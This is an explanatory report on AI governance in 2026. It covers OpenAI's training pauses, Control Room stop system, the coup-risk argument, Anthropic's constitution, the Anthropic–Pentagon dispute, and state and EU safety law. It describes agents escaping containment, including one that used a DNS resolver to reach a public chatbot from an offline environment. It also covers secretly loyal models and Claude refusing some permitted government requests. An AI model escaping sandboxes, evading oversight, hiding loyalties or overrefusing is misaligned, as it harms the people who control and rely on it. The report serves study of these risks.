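OpenAI first paused some of its training in summer 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

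The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent was working on a search task in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since tightening security in August.

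The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause the run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, they took about five times that long to stop the run.

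OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, instead dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents. That may be when OpenAI announced the pause. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that running the most capable models "remains stopped", which fits the earlier date.

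It is not publicly clear who ordered the pause. Carroll announced that the pause was continuing but did not claim to have ordered it. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming the fix and testing the system further, and it decided to retrain the model involved from a fresh start.

Anthropic chose differently, arguing in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held and citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but each was judging its own safeguards while a competitor was ready to take advantage of any delay.

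### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop models during research. The system connects to every job that runs a model on the company's research computers and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. It can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store their permission to run a model before checking it again. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

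This improves technical control, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, people knew about the alert for two and a half hours before the run stopped. If they spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped little. OpenAI now also pauses a job automatically if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make the decision in that case.

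More people also have the authority to stop a model than to release it. Under the August rules, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the job without waiting for the chief executive. That makes sense, because pausing a job by mistake usually wastes some computing time, while a mistaken release can be permanent. OpenAI has been much less specific about who can make the bigger decision to stop a whole training programme.

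### Sharma's three tests

Sharma proposes that boards test a power to pause by asking whether someone has the authority to use it, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and whether anyone who bypasses it faces consequences.

He wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot act first and justify it later. OpenAI's rule for a single job does fairly well by this standard because it specifies the teams, the trigger and the time limit. For the September pause, OpenAI published conditions for restarting but did not say who judged that it had met them.

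His financial test is a 90-day delay, including its effect on executives' pay. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company could keep selling its existing models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman as later writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that OpenAI would accept some loss, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a delay eight times as long just before a major launch.

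The third test is the hardest for outsiders to apply. Sharma wants any bypass to be reported promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever was responsible. Mira Murati's testimony about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo describes such a bypass, and no consequences for it are publicly known. Enforcement is also unclear in Altman and Brockman's own proposal that AI companies agree on shared limits to superintelligence. Constantin points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

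Altman has publicly defended the September pause, so it is poor evidence of whether anyone could impose a pause on him. A better test would be a delay that the chief executive opposes and the company can barely afford.

### What a few insiders could do with AI workers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worry about a model that does exactly what a few powerful people want, whereas the danger discussed so far has been a model that nobody restrains in time. They argue that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse, leak the plan or quit. If AI systems can do all of these people's work, he no longer needs their cooperation.

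OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company could not build anything without them. Staff would have less of this power if AI agents did most of the research. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has already used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. At the invented company Larkfield, the engineers could still resign in protest, but the founder might carry on without them.

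Davidson and his co-authors identify three main risk factors. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or an institution. Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. If that model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons. Internal deployment makes such exclusive access possible, since outsiders may not know what the model can do.

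They propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share access to their strongest systems with several groups. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could put a secretly loyal model into an entire army.

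There is good reason to doubt that insiders could use such a model to carry out a coup today. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments without anybody telling them to, so a plotter's AI agents might not follow his instructions either. But companies are working hard to make their models more obedient, and each success makes the models more useful to a plotter and institutional control more important.

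Competition might also prevent a coup, because rival companies and governments would have powerful AI of their own. This depends on how far ahead the leader is and whether the others notice what is happening. A lead of a few months may be enough for a coup if AI is speeding up AI research, or it may be of little use against an army still made up of people.

The proposal to share access is the most debatable part. Each additional group with access to a dangerous model can misuse it or have it stolen. Sharing it with a few auditors, officials and outside researchers is much safer than publishing the weights, but someone has to choose them, and if a chief executive does, he could choose his friends.

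The argument is a forecast, and no one has yet carried out a coup in this way. On a smaller scale, though, xAI says that a single employee has already changed what Grok told the public about a political subject, and that colleagues found out afterwards.

### Rules on whom a model obeys

If AI systems replace the people who could refuse an order, one response is to train the systems to refuse some orders. Anthropic does this with the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products with Claude, and then the people who use those products. This ranking is not strict, and Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic that is seriously unethical.

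The constitution also contains a few absolute rules. One is that Claude must never help an individual or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Davidson and his co-authors, that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those people and refuse. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those gaining power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

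Anthropic says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, with safety meaning that it does not undermine appropriate human oversight. Claude can object to being paused or retrained, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so Claude could have bad values without knowing it. If someone steals the model or an insider bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making, Claude should stop helping and become passive.

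Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, is stricter. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agent that escaped on 20 September did the opposite when it got around network restrictions to try to answer a research question. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

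### Should a model refuse its own maker?

The case for refusal is that it could work when every other check has failed. A board may learn of a plot too late to stop it, and a court will. A model that refuses to help plan a coup can stop it at the start, and one rule covers every copy, even if thousands are running. Most people also think soldiers should refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, so it would be strange to replace them with machines that would obey the order.

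The argument against letting a model overrule its company is that the model may be wrong, and nobody elected it. It often sees only a small part of the situation, so it can mistake a legitimate security test for an attack, and a saboteur could persuade it that the company's directors are criminals. Unlike a single mistaken employee, a model can make the same error in every copy at once. If it also resists correction, the people responsible for it cannot fix the error.

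These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for refusal is mostly about a model declining to take part, while the most serious dangers come from a model that actively resists human control. If a model refuses to help but accepts being switched off, people can still do the work themselves or retrain it. Anthropic's constitution draws roughly this line, which seems right as long as nobody can verify a model's values. The drawback is that a model that always accepts retraining will also accept it from a bad owner.

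The main weakness of relying on a model to refuse certain orders is that a chief executive who controls training can order a version without that rule and use it only inside the company. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, so it might not cover such a version. The rule therefore needs to be backed by human checks. OpenAI lists approval by several people among the controls that protect its unreleased model weights. If companies required the same approval for any change to a model's loyalties, and let outside auditors check the result, an insider would again need someone else's cooperation.

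## 2026: Anthropic and the US Defense Department dispute permitted uses

Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Eight months later the department formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow two uses of Claude.

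The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### The two uses

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it by itself. The Defense Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

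Chief executive Dario Amodei opposed using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, officials might lawfully collect far more records than their analysts could ever read, but an AI system could read them all.

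Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he was right, the dispute was more about who could prohibit these uses than about whether the military would pursue them.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

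The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic "hostile". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

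### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the department had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

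The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to exclusions under this law. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

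On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant. The majority also concluded that the department had not punished Anthropic for its speech. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won contracts, and that the department acted only after Anthropic refused the clause.

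The judges considered some of the same facts. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Lin saw no sign of malice in the episode, but the majority read the 2018 law as not requiring malice.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was about deception and sabotage and did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Her reading fits the surrounding words better, since "manipulate" ends a list that starts with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which supports the majority's reading.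 CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could cause ordinary licence terms to be treated as a security risk. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in making this argument.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected it to agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Because of Lin's ruling, contractors can still use Claude for other business, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

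### What a government can force a company to do

A government's simplest option is to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so. Refusing to buy cannot make a company hand over a model or change its rules. It only costs the company money, and in this case not much. The two-year, $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

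Excluding a company from supply chains costs it far more, because other firms have to drop it too. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Exclusion can't compel the company to hand over anything either, and leaves the government with less access to the model. But the threat of exclusion can push a company to change its rules. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

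The Defense Department's lawyers argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have been enough to protect the company.

The Defense Production Act is the only one of the three tools that compels a company to supply something. Passed in 1950, it lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The government could probably use it to get Claude on Anthropic's normal terms, but it is much less clear that the act could force Anthropic to change those terms. Under the rules for priority orders, a company can generally turn down a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that Claude without the two limits is a product it doesn't sell, and the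 government would answer that it wants the same software with a clause removed.

The government's answer works better for limits in a contract than for limits trained into the model. Anthropic could delete a contract clause in a minute, but removing a trained refusal would take engineering work, and ordering the company to do that work would raise harder constitutional questions. An order to hand over the weights would also be contentious, because the act's power to seize property lapsed in the 1950s. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has had to decide these questions. Lin noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security.

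### What the refusal changed

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. On 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on a very bad day for his own company, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the deal contained. Google later accepted any lawful use as well.

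Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the government could do with AI. It did cause delay and expense, because contractors had to find where they relied on Claude and some had to rebuild their products. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, that spring.

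A joint refusal would have been harder to work around. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, the department would have had to accept them, settle for weaker models or test the Defense Production Act in court. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Elected officials or the supplier

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a programme, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Officers can't sensibly plan an operation that depends on a phone call to a supplier, and they would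 need many such calls if every maker of engines, satellites and software kept its own list of forbidden uses. The right that lets one executive forbid mass surveillance would also let another with worse judgement forbid the defence of an ally he dislikes.

This is a good argument about who should command the military, but it depends on the law already forbidding what it should. Congress is slow, and officials often decide in secret what the law allows, long before a judge considers the question. Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law should forbid but did not.

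Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, a company that declines to sell something for a particular purpose leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere, build its own or ask Congress for a law. The company also knows how its model fails, so its warning that the model is unsafe for some job is useful information. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance, which was largely a judgement about what a free society should permit. If AI replaces soldiers who could refuse an illegal order, its supplier may be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

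The two positions are mostly compatible, because a government can decide what its forces do while a company decides what it sells. They conflict when the government punishes a company for refusing, or when it has no other supplier. If there is no other supplier, a few executives could set a country's military policy, and the argument for overruling them by law becomes much stronger. A refusal is easiest to defend when the government can buy from someone else, but it also has the least effect then.

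### What Anthropic could see

The department said it feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. According to evidence in Lin's court that the government did not rebut, once Anthropic has supplied a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Nor can it access the risk scores that Claude Gov records for prompts. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it.

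The appeals court's majority fairly replied that the department needs new versions to keep up, and Anthropic shapes each one in training, so the company keeps some power over the customer even though it can't change the copy already in use. Testing might not find a hidden change. But the same is true of any company's models, including those of the rivals the department turned to.

Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract, and they were also hard to enforce because the company could not see inside the department's systems. If an officer had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out from a contractor or a newspaper, if at all. Bot Mutiny describes press reports that in January, for example, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a military software company, about the role of its technology in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás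 Maduro. Michael later cited an executive's questions about a military operation as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

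## 2025 and 2026: What laws, regulators and courts can demand

The Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude, and punished the company when it refused. AI safety laws are meant to make companies more careful, but few let an official stop a model.

Holding an AI company accountable can mean making it disclose what it is doing, answer for the harm it causes, or stop when someone else decides it should. A restaurant is accountable in all three ways, since it posts its inspection results, a customer with food poisoning can sue, and an inspector can close the kitchen. American law on advanced AI mostly requires companies to disclose information. Courts deal with harm under much older laws, and no state safety law lets an official block a release.

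### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

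A large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework. But the company writes the framework, and it can weaken a rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. At Larkfield, an invented company, the founder could not lawfully ignore a testing rule, but he could perhaps rewrite it, launch on 1 March, and publish the change and his justification later that month.

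Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly requires that someone has been hurt or killed, or that a catastrophic risk has come true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

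SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

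The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators did not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the law lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for stricter rules later. This approach is reasonable if serious harm comes slowly enough for legislators to learn from smaller incidents, but it works less well if the law doesn't require companies to report those incidents.

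### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same two thresholds as California's law, but companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will not be able to request those reports, and California's are confidential too. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

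The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments removed the ban on release, but New York created an office that can write further rules. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

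The European Union's rules are stronger than California's. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

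The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that is $900 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

A company does not need the Commission's approval before a release, though, and a recall applies only in Europe. The rules also apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover models a company uses only internally. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

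### Whether Washington can override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Neither had done so to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. About two weeks before Trump's order, 36 state attorneys general had urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

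SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the Pentagon could perhaps negotiate terms that exempt a company from part of the law.

### When shareholders can sue directors

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to supervise a company. Delaware lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. The shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to have the company's main risks reported to them, or consciously ignored the warnings they received.

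In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim for failure of oversight go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. The company's products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died, and its board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. In 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that executives owe a duty of oversight too.

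An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they kept receiving reports of escaped agents and never discussed them. Judges are more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. SB 53 may help shareholders who sue, because it makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework. Any damages go to the company, not to the shareholder who sues or to the people the company harmed.

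Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, but only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the values reported for its restructuring in October 2025, so 2% would have cost about $10 billion. Few investors other than Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could have met that minimum alone.

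A stock market listing makes such a suit far easier to bring, but winning is not much easier because the legal test for the duty is so lenient.

### People harmed by a model

People who own no shares cannot use either route. The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people the company affects, but under Delaware's statute this requirement creates no duty to those people. Buying a share after the harm would not help much, because a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares at the time of the misconduct.

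People injured by an AI system can sue the company that built it. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. In March 2026, for example, a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that long conversations with ChatGPT had made her severely mentally ill (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

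A product liability claim can be easier to win than a negligence claim, because a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service could therefore decide many cases. Causation will often be the harder problem. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital has to prove that the model made a difference and that the criminal is not solely to blame.

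### State suits and federal inquiries

State attorneys general can sue AI companies without waiting for an injured person to do so. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Naming Altman matters because a judgment against him would affect him personally, while a company can treat a fine as a cost of business.

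By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had conditionally agreed to the company's restructuring a year earlier, then sued over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. He relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI.

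Bonta wants the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its Foundation, to each pay $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the judge counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading statement.

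Bonta also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could forbid some kinds of testing until containment improved, which would give a judge something close to the power to stop a model. But the judge would probably use that power long after the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it does not show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

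OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Outsiders learned the larger number because Bonta could demand answers in the investigation. He complains that he otherwise got little beyond public material and redacted messages.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has no power to license AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would presumably fight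 such a demand harder.

Private groups can also ask a court to stop a company. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies themselves predict catastrophe and have no reliable way to control their systems. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which could end the case before a judge considers the danger.

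### What employees may reveal

Regulators often depend on employees to tell them what to ask for. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

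The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share the reports with directors at least quarterly, but not with a director accused in the report.

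These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a lawful but dangerous experiment has to rely on general Californian law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist, although the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements that way. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

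### Two proposals for stopping a model

Two proposals of 2026 would let the federal government stop a model, but they require very different proof.

On 16 October, Politico published the first, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the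 result. A judge in Washington would make the final decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic called these "sensible policies". A high threshold and a judge would protect companies from officials who want to punish them, and Anthropic had just had such a dispute with the Defense Department. Critics say it may be too late to prevent a danger by the time anyone can prove it is imminent. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below the threshold, so the government would have had to prove that the same model was about to do something far worse.

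Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He could be right, because the draft would override some state laws. Bonta's claim does not require proof that 50 people are about to die, and a broad override might eliminate that claim. Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

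Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the second proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because Congress would already have decided that such systems are too dangerous to build, an enforcer would presumably have to prove only that a system fits the definition, not that it is about to hurt anyone.

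Supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late to stop it. This argument is strong if the companies are right about how fast they are progressing. The main difficulty is defining what to ban. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue, unless their governments agreed to a ban too.

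Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers drafting the ban would have to decide when a model that helps write its company's software is improving itself.

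## November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares under a trust and a founders' share

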